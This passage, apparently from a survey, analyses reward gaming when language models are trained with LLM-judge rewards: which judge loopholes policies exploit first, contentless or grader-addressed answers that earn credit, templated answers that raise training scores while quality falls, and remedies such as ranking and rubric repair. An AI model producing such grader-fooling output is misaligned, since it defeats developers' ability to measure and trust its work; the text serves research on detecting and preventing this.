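*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured this habit and combined it with the judge's error rate. The experiments, run at Columbia University, used mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge, a language model, compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Such judges sometimes accept responses with no mathematical content, such as stray symbols, bare claims of correctness or text addressed to the grader. The researchers studied 14 families of these responses.

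For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded examples to expect in one training step:

Exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as a correct answer. Before training, the researchers measured this rate on 471 problems and used 4,000 sampled answers to estimate how often the policy produced each pattern.

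Each step in the paper's setup has 256 answers, eight for each of 32 problems. If the policy produces one pattern in 2% of its answers and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.61, or 3.1 rewarded answers per step. For another pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time, the exposure is 1.2. The judge accepts the second pattern at a higher rate, but the first produces almost three times as many rewarded answers per step, so the policy should exploit the first pattern sooner.

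The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between three versions of the policy so that each pattern appeared at all three. With the same judge, this changed how often the policy produced a pattern but not the pattern's false-positive rate.

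The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Every ten steps, the policy was tested by answering 100 problems twice. For each pattern, the test measured the share of all answers that showed the pattern, were wrong and fooled the judge. A pattern counted as exploited when this share was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive tests.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the pattern's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the policy produced it. The first exploited pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 runs and was the most frequently produced in only 2, and in 5 runs it ranked highest on neither measure.

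Exposure also indicated whether gaming would occur at all. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with three judges that were not used to set it. The false-positive rate fell less short here than in predicting the first exploit. In the 24 runs with the other four judges, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the false-positive rate alone.

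Higher accuracy on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. A judge fine-tuned to check mathematics was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, compared with 93.3% for the original model. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the contentless patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%.

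### Predicting the step

Across the 12 first exploits, exploitation began at a step close to 280 divided by the exposure. By this rule, the pattern with an exposure of 3.1 would take hold near step 90 and would already have spread by the time the one with an exposure of 1.2 took hold, after about 240 steps. This suggests that a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before it takes over, so the pattern rewarded most often takes over first.

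Lyu and colleagues then tested their predictions on six new runs, each with only two patterns in its fine-tuning data. The patterns made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, compared with about a quarter in the main runs. The researchers chose each pair so that exposure ranked the two patterns differently from one of its two components. In one pair, for example, the policy produced one pattern in 1.9% of its answers, and the judge accepted it on 30% of problems. The policy produced the other pattern in 1.4% of its answers, but the judge accepted it on 90% of problems. The less frequent pattern had the higher exposure, 3.2 compared with 1.4, and the policy exploited it first.

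Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Exploitation began within the predicted range each time, but always earlier than the central estimate, at 62% to 73% of the estimated number of steps. The timing rule may therefore depend on how the researchers prepared the policy.

In four more runs, a program rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after noticing a loophole. In two of them, it rejected the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the first exploit did not change. In the other two, it rejected the pattern that the policy had previously exploited first. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, after which the policy exploited another pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs. Closing one loophole at a time may help little if another pattern has nearly the same exposure.

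### Why only hard problems led to gaming

Lyu and colleagues trained on a hard set of problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy set, which it solved five to seven times. In 7 of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy set did not spread even though their exposures were as high as 9.4.

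GRPO's advantage formula can explain this. When rewards are 1 or 0 and the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

The factor 7/8 appears because this version of the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of answers. If the judge accepts one answer in eight, that answer's advantage is 2.47. If it accepts six, each has an advantage of 0.54. On a hard problem, an answer with no content that fools the judge may be the only one to receive a reward, so the update reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, it receives no more than the correct answers in its group.

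In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of all answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. The advantage of an accepted exploit was therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

The rejected attempts matter as well. Averaged over its successes and failures, a pattern that the judge accepts with probability f has an expected advantage of roughly

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

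For a pattern with a false-positive rate of 61%, this quantity is about +0.98 when the judge accepts 21% of the other answers and −0.06 when it accepts 64%, so the same pattern would spread on hard problems and slowly disappear on easy ones. Multiplying this quantity by how often the policy produced the pattern separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it ranked patterns on easy problems lower.

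The two sets also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar tendency outside training. Most of the models tested cheated more often as puzzle games became harder.

### When one exploit replaces another

Exposure describes the policy before training, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern appeared 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300, although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

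In all six of the study's runs where a second exploit appeared, the judge accepted it more often than the first. This again follows from comparing each answer's reward with the group mean. Early in training, the judge accepts about 21% of answers, so exploits with false-positive rates of 61% and 90% both score well above the mean, and the one the policy produces more often spreads faster. Once the 61% exploit fills most of each group, the mean reward approaches 0.61. Training then favors the 90% exploit, which still scores above the mean, and discourages honest attempts at hard problems, which score far below it because they have roughly a one-in-five chance of acceptance.

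The second pattern can replace the first only if the policy still produces it. In one run, the policy had stopped producing it by the time it would have had the advantage, and the first exploit remained dominant. The judge's false-positive rate is therefore a poor predictor of which exploit comes first, but a better predictor of which may come next.

### Other influences on timing

Exposure compares patterns within one run, where they all face the same training settings. Comparing runs is harder, as *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in 325 runs on coding problems with deliberate loopholes. The paper defines onset as the first training step at which at least half the answers exploited a loophole. A policy that often exploited loopholes before training could still reach onset later than one that rarely did. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and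 the number of answers per problem.

Sampling more answers per problem tended to make gaming start earlier, as the exposure formula would predict, because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare exploit. Gaming also started earlier when easy problems came first than it did with many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploits. Their explanation agrees with the results on hard mathematics problems. They also used a simulator fitted to a few earlier runs to choose four other orders of the same problems. With these, gaming began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders.

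Onset also varies between runs with identical settings. When Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict that of five more with the same settings, the average error was 23.5%. Variation that large could reverse the order of CHERRL's early onsets, such as steps 68 and 91, but could hardly explain the gap between steps 68 and 478.

### From mathematics to rubrics

Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, mathematics problems with reference answers, and patterns they deliberately taught the policy. No one has directly tested whether their results extend to rubrics.

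The same calculation should apply to rubrics, with a false-positive rate for each criterion and a reward that depends on its weight. If so, the shortcuts with the highest exposure would be near misses that already occur in ordinary answers. An answer that recommends paracetamol but omits the dose is far more common than one that is just a stray symbol, so the policy can receive undeserved credit from the first step. This would fit the Scale AI team's medical run with GPT-4o-mini, where the exploitation rate was already high at the start and rose without a sudden onset. A stock phrase that the policy almost never writes at first could appear much later, as self-praise did in CHERRL.

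Developers could estimate the exposure of common near misses by grading a few thousand answers with both the training judge and a reference judge. Rare shortcuts are harder to measure. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to estimate how often a policy samples very rare exploits, but early in training the estimates are too low by orders of magnitude.

The effect of difficulty may not carry over to rubric rewards. In the mathematics experiments, an exploit and a correct answer both earned 1, so on an easy problem the exploit had no benefit over solving the problem. A rubric's weighted sum lets a reply earn points for both its quality and an exploit. Among equally good replies, a boast that earns even one extra point can determine which has the higher advantage. Easy prompts could therefore reinforce shortcuts too, although these would tend to be added to a good answer rather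 than replace it.

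## Quality that falls while the reward rises, and answers that turn into templates

A shortcut added to a good answer does limited harm, but over several hundred training steps shortcuts can displace the content, so that answers get worse while the training judge's scores keep rising. Yang and colleagues at Scale AI documented this in detail while testing rubric dropout, a remedy that hides a random part of each rubric at every step. The decline appeared in their baseline runs, which did not use dropout.

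### A peak at step 240

The team trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the HealthBench-Hard prompts, and both the training judge and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each answer against its rubric.

Both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Judging by the reference scores, training from step 240 to step 600 made the policy worse overall.

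The decline was much steeper in science. The team tested the policy on 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a collection of scholarly questions, after removing any that also appeared in training. The reference judge's score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% at step 600.

Runs with two smaller models followed the same course. In this table, the training judge's average is the reference judge's average plus the reported gap between the two. All figures are percentages, and the averages cover steps 400 to 600:

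| Field and model size | Reference judge, best score | Reference judge, average | Training judge, average | Criteria overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 68.5 | 40.4 |
| Medicine, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 70.1 | 47.1 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 87.6 | 37.3 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 88.2 | 46.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 82.5 | 48.3 |

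The smaller models lost a larger share of their best score than the 8B model did: 17–18% versus 10% in medicine, and 32–34% versus 25% in science. The training judge's average medical scores for the models were within four points of one another, even though the reference judge scored the largest model 12 points above the smallest.

The decline in medicine is small and should be read with caution. Each best score is the highest of about 30 evaluations, so some drop from it would occur by chance. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, but they repeated one medical run of the 4B model with dropout. The two averages were 23.1 and 26.2, a difference as large as the 8B model's entire decline in medicine. The main evidence for a real decline in medicine is that all three model sizes show a similar pattern. In science, the falls of 16 to 22 points are too large to dismiss as chance.

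Even the early rise may not mean the answers improved in every respect, because both judges graded with a rubric. In the ProRubric experiments, appropriateness fell within the first 50 steps.

### Why a constant bias cannot explain the gap

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is not an infallible judge, and a large gap between two judges may mean only that one is lenient and the other strict. Yang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from the size of the gap. Their evidence is that the two curves move apart. Suppose each judge reports the true quality of the answers, Q, plus a fixed bias:

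Training judge's score = Q + b

Reference judge's score = Q + c

The gap is then b − c throughout training. If true quality rises from 40 to 50, scores from a judge that adds 30 points rise from 70 to 80, and scores from a judge that subtracts 10 rise from 30 to 40. Fixed biases can't make one curve rise while the other falls, so at least one judge's error must have changed as the policy's answers changed.

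This reasoning does not show which judge changed. The reference judge may have scored the later answers too harshly because of something such as their format. At step 600 in science, the training judge credited 89.5% of the criteria and the reference judge 46.0%. Only 0.1% of the criteria were credited by the reference judge alone, so the disagreement was not random, but either a lenient training judge or an overly strict reference judge would produce these numbers.

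The answers themselves are better evidence. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which few readers would consider an improvement. But nobody graded these answers by hand, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

### How one layout takes over

The rubrics partly encourage such answers. RubricHub includes a medical question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. A sentence or two would answer it, but the rubric has 16 criteria. They require a separate section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two medical names for the injury that each appear at least twice. Another rubric, for a simple question about rolling a die, requires at least four numbered sections with descriptive headings.

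Requirements like these recur across prompts, so training can reinforce a layout more often than a particular fact. The 600 steps amount to about 1.3 passes through the training data, so the policy trains on each prompt only once or twice. Knowing when a feverish baby needs emergency care helps with very few prompts, while headings can earn credit on any prompt whose rubric rewards organization. In the science runs, the dataset size implies about 64 prompts per step. If half of their rubrics rewarded a clear layout, training could reinforce headings in about 32 groups at every step.

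GRPO limits this, because a criterion stops affecting the update once every answer in the group meets it. A reward for clear layout can therefore explain why all answers gain headings, but not why the headings multiply until the answers contain little else. Errors by the training judge may explain that growth. The other Scale AI study found that judges often credit an answer just for mentioning a criterion's topic. A reply with the heading "When to seek emergency care" above an empty list might then earn the same five points as a reply that describes the warning signs.

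In that case, a proper discussion of the warning signs takes up space that more headings could fill. More headings would raise the training judge's score and lower the reference judge's. They would also make answers longer, which fits the science results, where every answer from late in training reached the length limit. Yang and colleagues did not test each step of this explanation, but they also attribute the decline to shortcuts that satisfy generic criteria.

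At step 600, the reference judge found that the baseline science policy met 41.9% of the criteria that ask for a comparison, while a policy trained with dropout met 55.9%. The figures were much closer for criteria that ask for an example, at 59.5% and 63.4%. This pattern is consistent with answers turning into templates, because a template can accommodate an example more easily than a comparison, which has to say how two things differ.

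Answers can also turn into very short templates when the reward is based on a reference answer instead of a rubric. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with the known answer and accepted or rejected it. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It ended up writing only the sort of phrase that introduces a solution, with no solution after it, and the judge kept rewarding it.

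In later tests on five benchmarks, the same judge accepted contentless responses 66.8% of the time on average, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with those of people (0.88, where 1 is perfect). The difference between the two rewards probably explains why the two collapses went in opposite directions. A typical science rubric has about 27 criteria, so each extra heading is another chance of credit. When the reward is a single verdict on the final answer, the policy gains nothing by writing more than it needs to get a "yes".

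### Measuring the loss of variety

Policy entropy gives a rough measure of how predictable the answers have become. At each point in an answer, the policy assigns a probability p to every possible next token, and the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p

With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69. If one of them has a probability of 95%, the entropy is 0.20. Training software averages the entropy over all the tokens in the policy's answers.

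In Yang and colleagues' science runs, entropy between steps 300 and 600 averaged 0.295 for the baseline and 0.347 with dropout. Entropy was also higher with dropout in the medical runs, but by less. These averages cover only the period after the peak, so they do not show how far entropy had fallen or when the fall began.

Entropy is also an indirect measure of template writing, because it measures how much the answer to one prompt could vary, while templates are similarities between answers to different prompts. A policy could use the same six sections in every reply and still have fairly high entropy if the wording within them varied. The more direct evidence for templates in these runs comes from reading the answers.

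### Runs in which the reward fell too

In two other runs, quality peaked and then declined, but the training judge's scores declined too. Reward gaming cannot easily explain this, because a policy that games its judge should keep getting high scores from that judge.

One of these runs trained a model for virtual try-on, which takes a photograph of a person and a picture of a garment and generates an image of the person wearing it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained the model with GRPO under several rewards. For the rubric reward, GPT-5-mini wrote 18 to 30 pass/fail criteria for a pair of pictures and checked the generated images against them.

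The reward peaked near iteration 40 and then collapsed, ending 0.16 below its starting level. The share of criteria that the judge marked as failed went the other way:

| Stage of training | Criteria failed |
|---|---|
| Iterations 1–5 | 11% |
| Iterations 6–19 | 14% |
| Around iteration 40 | 3% |
| Iteration 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge drifted, giving different verdicts on images of similar quality at different points in training. But the quality of the images seems to have changed. In a separate evaluation, GPT-5 counted errors and weighted them by severity. The model's error score was 6.0 before rubric training, about 5.1 at its best, and about 5.6 at iteration 60. If the images were getting worse, a consistent judge would also have marked more criteria as failed. To show drift, the researchers would have to give the judge the images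 from iteration 40 again, with the same rubrics, and get different verdicts.

Part of the decline may have been unrelated to rubrics. The researchers also trained a model on their own alternative reward, in which the judge scores an image by its errors. This model's error score also rose, from 4.8 at iteration 40 to 5.3 at iteration 60.

The rubric run nevertheless showed signs of gaming. The model tended to blur the details of garments, probably because a smooth image has fewer details that could fail a pass/fail criterion. Many of the criteria were also too generic to discourage this. In one rubric the researchers examined, 19 of the 37 criteria checked for common faults, such as duplicated limbs, that no image in the group had.

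The other run comes from *Autorubric*, whose best checkpoint gave shorter answers and scored higher, but the improvement did not last as training continued. The policy trained on only 321 prompts, going through them five times. Its average score on them rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.698 in the fifth. Its score on the held-out prompts peaked at step 25 and fell to 0.629 at step 45, well below where it started.

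The average answer length dropped from 1,158 tokens in the first pass to 782 in the third, then almost doubled to 1,452 in the fifth. Entropy fell from 1.0 to 0.3 over the run.

Overfitting probably doesn't explain the collapse, even though the training repeated a few prompts many times. A policy that had only memorized what works on those prompts should have kept scoring well on them, and this one did not. The training may have become unstable, for example because the updates were too large. It is hard to be sure, because the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, produced all of these scores. The researchers had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grade answers from the original model and from step 25, but not from the later steps in which the score collapsed.

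### Telling the explanations apart

Four different processes could produce a fall in quality after a peak, and each should leave its own pattern in the scores:

| Explanation | Training judge, training prompts | Training judge, new prompts | Reference judge, new prompts | Training judge, old answers graded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gaming | Rises | Rises | Levels off or falls | No change |
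| Ordinary overfitting | Rises | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Unstable training | Falls | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Drifting judge | Rises or falls | Rises or falls | No matching change | Changes |

The patterns are idealized, and a run can combine several of them. They still show why a developer needs to measure more than the training judge's scores on the training prompts. Every developer has those scores, but cannot use them alone to tell gaming from overfitting or from real improvement.

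Yang and colleagues' runs have the most informative design because both judges graded answers to new prompts. The score from the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose on those prompts too, which ordinary overfitting would not produce. The test rubrics also shared no criteria with the training rubrics, so the policy had learned something that earned credit from that judge under new criteria, as a general template would.

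The reference judge graded only answers to the test benchmarks, so the runs don't show how much quality fell on prompts like those used in training. In the other Scale AI study, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini also peaked around step 250, but the panel's score for it on prompts from the training collection barely fell afterwards. Yang and colleagues suggest that the damage is greatest on unfamiliar material.

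The try-on run has an independent measure of quality, but the old images were not graded again, so its results don't show whether the judge drifted or the model got worse. *Autorubric* has scores on both old and new prompts, which are evidence against simple overfitting, but it has no independent grader to check the decline. The run that Zhao and colleagues describe needs no reference judge, because an answer without content cannot be good and the judge's approval of such answers is enough to establish gaming.

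### Cause or symptom

Low entropy accompanied the decline in both the Rubric Dropout and the *Autorubric* runs. The loss of variety may have made the answers worse, or the same process may have caused both. Entropy often falls in successful training too, because reinforcement learning makes some answers more likely at the expense of others, so a fall in entropy is not in itself a sign of trouble.

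Templates would lower entropy even if they had no other effect on what the policy can write. On this view, falling entropy is a symptom of templated answers. Once an answer has repeated a heading pattern ten times, the next heading is easy to predict. If the tokens in ordinary prose have an average entropy of 0.4 and those in a repeated layout have almost none, an answer that is half layout averages about 0.2, even though its prose is as varied as before.

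Templates reduce the variety of answers, which could make the decline in quality harder to reverse. GRPO can reinforce a substantive answer only if the policy still writes one, and a policy that has settled on a template rarely does. Similar answers also tend to earn similar rewards, and GRPO then magnifies trivial differences, so adding a heading could receive as much reinforcement as a real improvement did earlier in training.

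The available runs don't show whether entropy or quality falls first. Yang and colleagues' entropy averages begin at step 300, after the scores peaked. Dropout kept both entropy and quality higher, but it works by changing the reward, which could have affected each separately. In *Autorubric*, entropy was falling in the later passes, when the scores also fell, which is consistent with either order.

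A more telling experiment would keep the rubric and the judge fixed and add a small reward for entropy. If the answers stayed varied and their quality still declined, lost variety could not be the main cause. If the decline slowed, lost variety would be part of the cause. Even then, developers would have to check that the policy was not just filling the same template with more varied words.

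## Scores that no longer tell answers apart, and sudden drops in reward

When a policy settles on a template or answers a prompt well every time, its answers resemble one another and tend to earn similar rewards. GRPO learns only from differences in reward among answers to the same prompt, so it has little to learn from in either case. Training can therefore stall or go wrong without any reward gaming.

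### When the differences within a group vanish

Suppose all four answers to the parent of the feverish baby meet all five criteria. Each earns 13/13, which is also the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the policy. The same happens if all four answers fail every criterion, as they can on a prompt that is too hard.

Scores that are almost equal cause a different problem, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

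| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.91, 0.90, 0.91 | 0.905 | 0.005 | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

GRPO reinforces a difference in score of 0.01 as strongly as a difference of 0.6. The larger difference could mean that two of the answers omit the emergency advice, while the smaller one may mean only that the judge, whose output is partly random, graded two answers slightly more generously.

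How much the rewards reveal about quality depends on the size of the judge's errors. If these errors are random and unrelated to quality, the correlation between reward and true quality within a group is

σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the standard deviation of true quality and σ_e is that of the judge's errors. With σ_q = 0.15 and σ_e = 0.05, the correlation is 0.95. If the answers later become so similar that σ_q falls to 0.02, it drops to 0.37, even though the judge is as accurate as before. The advantages stay as large as ever, so the policy keeps changing, but mostly in response to chance.

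A bias does not cancel out over many prompts as random errors tend to. A judge's slight preference for long answers hardly matters while only some answers contain the emergency advice, but once they all do, it can determine which answers score highest. A minor bias can therefore cause reward gaming when scores become less spread out.

### Ranking answers in a tournament

In January 2026, Zhang, Chen and colleagues, a team led by Alibaba researchers, named this problem discriminative collapse in *ArenaRL*. They trained models to plan trips and write research reports, tasks in which the policy runs many searches and calls other software before it answers. To demonstrate the problem, they had the judge repeatedly score each answer in a group of answers to one prompt. Scores for the same answer varied about as much as scores for different answers. The judge's errors also contribute to the variation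 between answers, so very little of that variation may have reflected quality. However, this single example does not show how common the problem is.

Their remedy is to rank the answers instead of scoring them separately. The judge reads two attempts side by side, including the reasoning and the software calls, and scores both against a rubric. It then repeats the comparison with the order reversed, to cancel any preference for one position, and the attempt with the higher total wins. A formula converts the final ranks into evenly spaced rewards:

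r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

Here N is the size of the group, and the best answer has rank 0. In a group of four, the rewards are always 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 comparisons, so Zhang and colleagues also tried cheaper tournaments. They measured how often the trained policies beat reference answers from commercial models, averaged over five kinds of travel task:

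| Training method | Comparisons per group of eight | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 16.4% |
| Each answer against one fixed opponent | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (answers with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

In the seeded tournament for a group of eight answers, the judge first compares seven of them with the eighth, which the policy generated by always choosing its most probable next token. These comparisons give a provisional ranking, which keeps the strongest answers apart in the early rounds of a seven-match knockout. This worked almost as well as comparing every pair, with half as many comparisons. Each comparison still takes two calls to the judge, so the group needs 28 calls instead of the 8 used in ordinary scoring, and each call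 covers two long attempts.

With 16 answers per group, ArenaRL's win rate rose to 41.8%. GRPO with ordinary scores reached 16.4%, no better than before reinforcement learning. On research reports, ArenaRL won 64.3% of comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. GRPO's win rate there covers only valid reports, which its policy produced for 17% of the prompts, down from 32% before reinforcement learning.

Ranking may not explain all of ArenaRL's gains. GRPO's judge received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also received the steps that led to it, which could be a large advantage on tasks that involve software calls. This difference is less of a concern for the writing tasks, where the policy makes no such calls. ArenaRL raised the average writing score from 72.2 to 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO. One of the two evaluation judges was also the training judge, although the evaluation verdicts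 matched human verdicts 73.9% of the time.

Ranking still amplifies noise. Four equally good answers receive advantages ranging from +1.34 to −1.34, just as four very different ones would. Ranking helps only if the judge makes fewer errors when comparing two answers than when scoring them separately.

### Finer grades and fewer ties

Letting the judge give partial credit is a way to separate answers that takes less work. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared true/false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. Suppose one reply to the parent opens with the emergency advice and another leaves it to the end of a long paragraph. A true/false judge may give both the full 5 points, while a judge that rates them 9 and 6 out of 10 gives them 4.5 and 3 points.

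The team used two measures of how often answers get the same reward. The tie rate is the share of answer pairs in a group with the same reward, and the uniformity rate is the share of groups in which all rewards are the same. If six of eight answers earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, a tie rate of 54%. GRPO can still learn from this group because its rewards are not all the same.

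The researchers trained two small policies, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, on medical and science questions. The training judge was either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and field, and lowered the uniformity rate in seven.

Fewer ties led to better policies mainly with the more capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B. With that judge, ratings produced the higher average test score in seven of eight comparisons, though the gains were small, averaging 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1 and reaching at most 0.032. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge, ratings produced the higher score in only three of eight. Its finer ratings separated more answers, but the differences may not have reflected quality.

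GPT-OSS-20B's ratings were also less accurate than its true/false verdicts, measured by agreement with the majority of three stronger models. But a training judge must also tell similar answers apart, which this measure does not test. In most settings, ratings were more consistent than verdicts when a judge regraded the same answer, which may have helped. Ratings require no additional calls to the judge.

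The order in which the judge writes also seemed to matter, though not because of ties. Judges that gave a verdict and then explained it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistake in the explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. But judges that gave no explanation also avoid this problem, and they produced the best policy in only three comparisons. A language model writes from left to right, so explaining a verdict afterward cannot change it. The difference between judges that explained afterward and those that gave no explanation must come from the wording of their instructions or from chance.

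### Rewards that do not discriminate and rewards that mislead

The same run can contain both missing differences and misleading ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in a paper from October 2026, measured how common each is. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on prompts from medicine, science, writing, role-play and instruction following. A stronger judge ranked the answers in each group by overall quality, and the team compared its ranking with the rewards:

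| Relationship between the reward and the stronger judge's ranking | Share of answer pairs |
|---|---|
| Reward gives no usable difference | 27.6% |
| Reward ranks the pair in the wrong order | 19.8% |
| Reward gives some other difference that does not reliably track quality | 14.2% |
| Reward and ranking agree | 38.4% |

Misleading differences, at 34.0% in total, were more common than missing ones. The stronger judge also makes errors, so the true share may be lower.

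The team's method, HarnessRL, responds differently to each kind of failure. If no answer meets a criterion, and none did earlier in training, the policy probably cannot yet do what the criterion requires. HarnessRL then adds guidance to the prompt, such as an example answer that meets the criterion. If the answers to a prompt already meet so many criteria that few still distinguish them, HarnessRL samples the prompt less often. If a criterion rewards something superficial, such as length, HarnessRL rewrites the criterion or changes its weight.

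Fixing one failure can cause another. If guidance helps every answer meet a criterion, that criterion no longer distinguishes between them, and a stricter criterion may be too hard for the policy to meet. HarnessRL therefore tests changes to the guidance and the rubric on the current policy before adopting them. New guidance must raise the average reward of freshly sampled answers. A rewritten criterion must lower the average reward of the existing answers, since a rise could just mean that the new wording is more lenient, and it must still separate those answers. Both changes must also stay within preset limits. A rewritten criterion that passes these tests is stricter but may still not track quality.

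At the end of training, the reward agreed with the stronger judge on 48.9% of pairs, compared with 38.4% under ordinary GRPO. The difference in reward between the two answers was therefore still missing or unreliable for about half of the pairs. The policy scored 64.5 on new prompts from the training collection and 49.8 on outside benchmarks, 3.0 and 2.8 points above the best alternative. The margins were similar with a 9-billion-parameter model.

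HarnessRL also reached its best version in a little over half as many steps, but it did not necessarily use less computation, because each step involves more work. A step draws 512 prompts, and the method examines each draw separately. For any failure it finds, it can run up to three rounds of proposing and testing changes, which may require new answers or new grades.

### A drop in reward when the rubric disappears

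Guidance of this kind can itself lead to a sudden drop in reward. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuscaRL, which shows the policy part of the rubric while it writes its training answers, to help it produce good answers that it would rarely find unaided. In each group of eight answers, one has the whole rubric in its prompt, one has none of it, and the rest have shares in between. The update then treats all eight as replies to the prompt without the rubric, so the policy learns to write such answers unaided.

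RuscaRL withdraws the rubric during training by multiplying each answer's share by

λ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(125(t − 0.2)))

where t is the fraction of training completed. In a run of 500 steps, λ is 92% at step 90, 50% at step 100 and 8% at step 110. Almost all of the guidance thus disappears within 20 steps.

In August 2026, Hou, Liu and colleagues reproduced the method with this schedule in *RISE-RL*. Their team, like that of Zhou and colleagues, includes researchers at the carmaker Li Auto. They describe two runs, one with Qwen3-4B on writing and one with Qwen3-14B on chat. In both, the reward started high, fell abruptly after about 100 steps and then recovered gradually, but ended below its initial level. Entropy rose sharply in the writing run and fluctuated around its initial level in the chat run.

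The average reward would probably drop somewhat even if training had done no harm, because the model loses the help it was getting from the rubric. Before step 90, most answers benefit from the model being shown part of the rubric, and after step 110 almost none do.

The drop in reward alone is a poor guide to the outcome. The chat and writing policies had similar reward curves, but only the chat policy improved substantially on tests that did not use the rubric. Its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 21.1% to 46.0%, not far below the 49.9% from ordinary rubric training. The writing policy scored 56.8 on WritingBench, barely above its original 56.1 and far below the 70.9 from ordinary rubric training.

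Hou and colleagues suggest that a long list of criteria may distract the policy from the user's request and lead to answers unlike those it would write unaided. RuscaRL also puts guided and unguided answers in the same group, which changes the advantages of both. Suppose two guided answers earn 0.9 and 0.8, and two unguided ones earn 0.5 and 0.4. If GRPO compared the unguided answers only with each other, their advantages would be +1 and −1. In the mixed group they are −0.73 and −1.21, so training discourages even the better unguided answer. When the rubric is removed, the policy has to answer from the prompt alone, although training has mostly discouraged such answers until then.

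The original RuscaRL paper describes smoother training. In its main experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, entropy rose and then fell while the validation score kept improving. The final HealthBench score was 56.4, compared with 52.0 for training that used the rubric only for grading. The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, because one is based on scores on test prompts and the other on the training reward.

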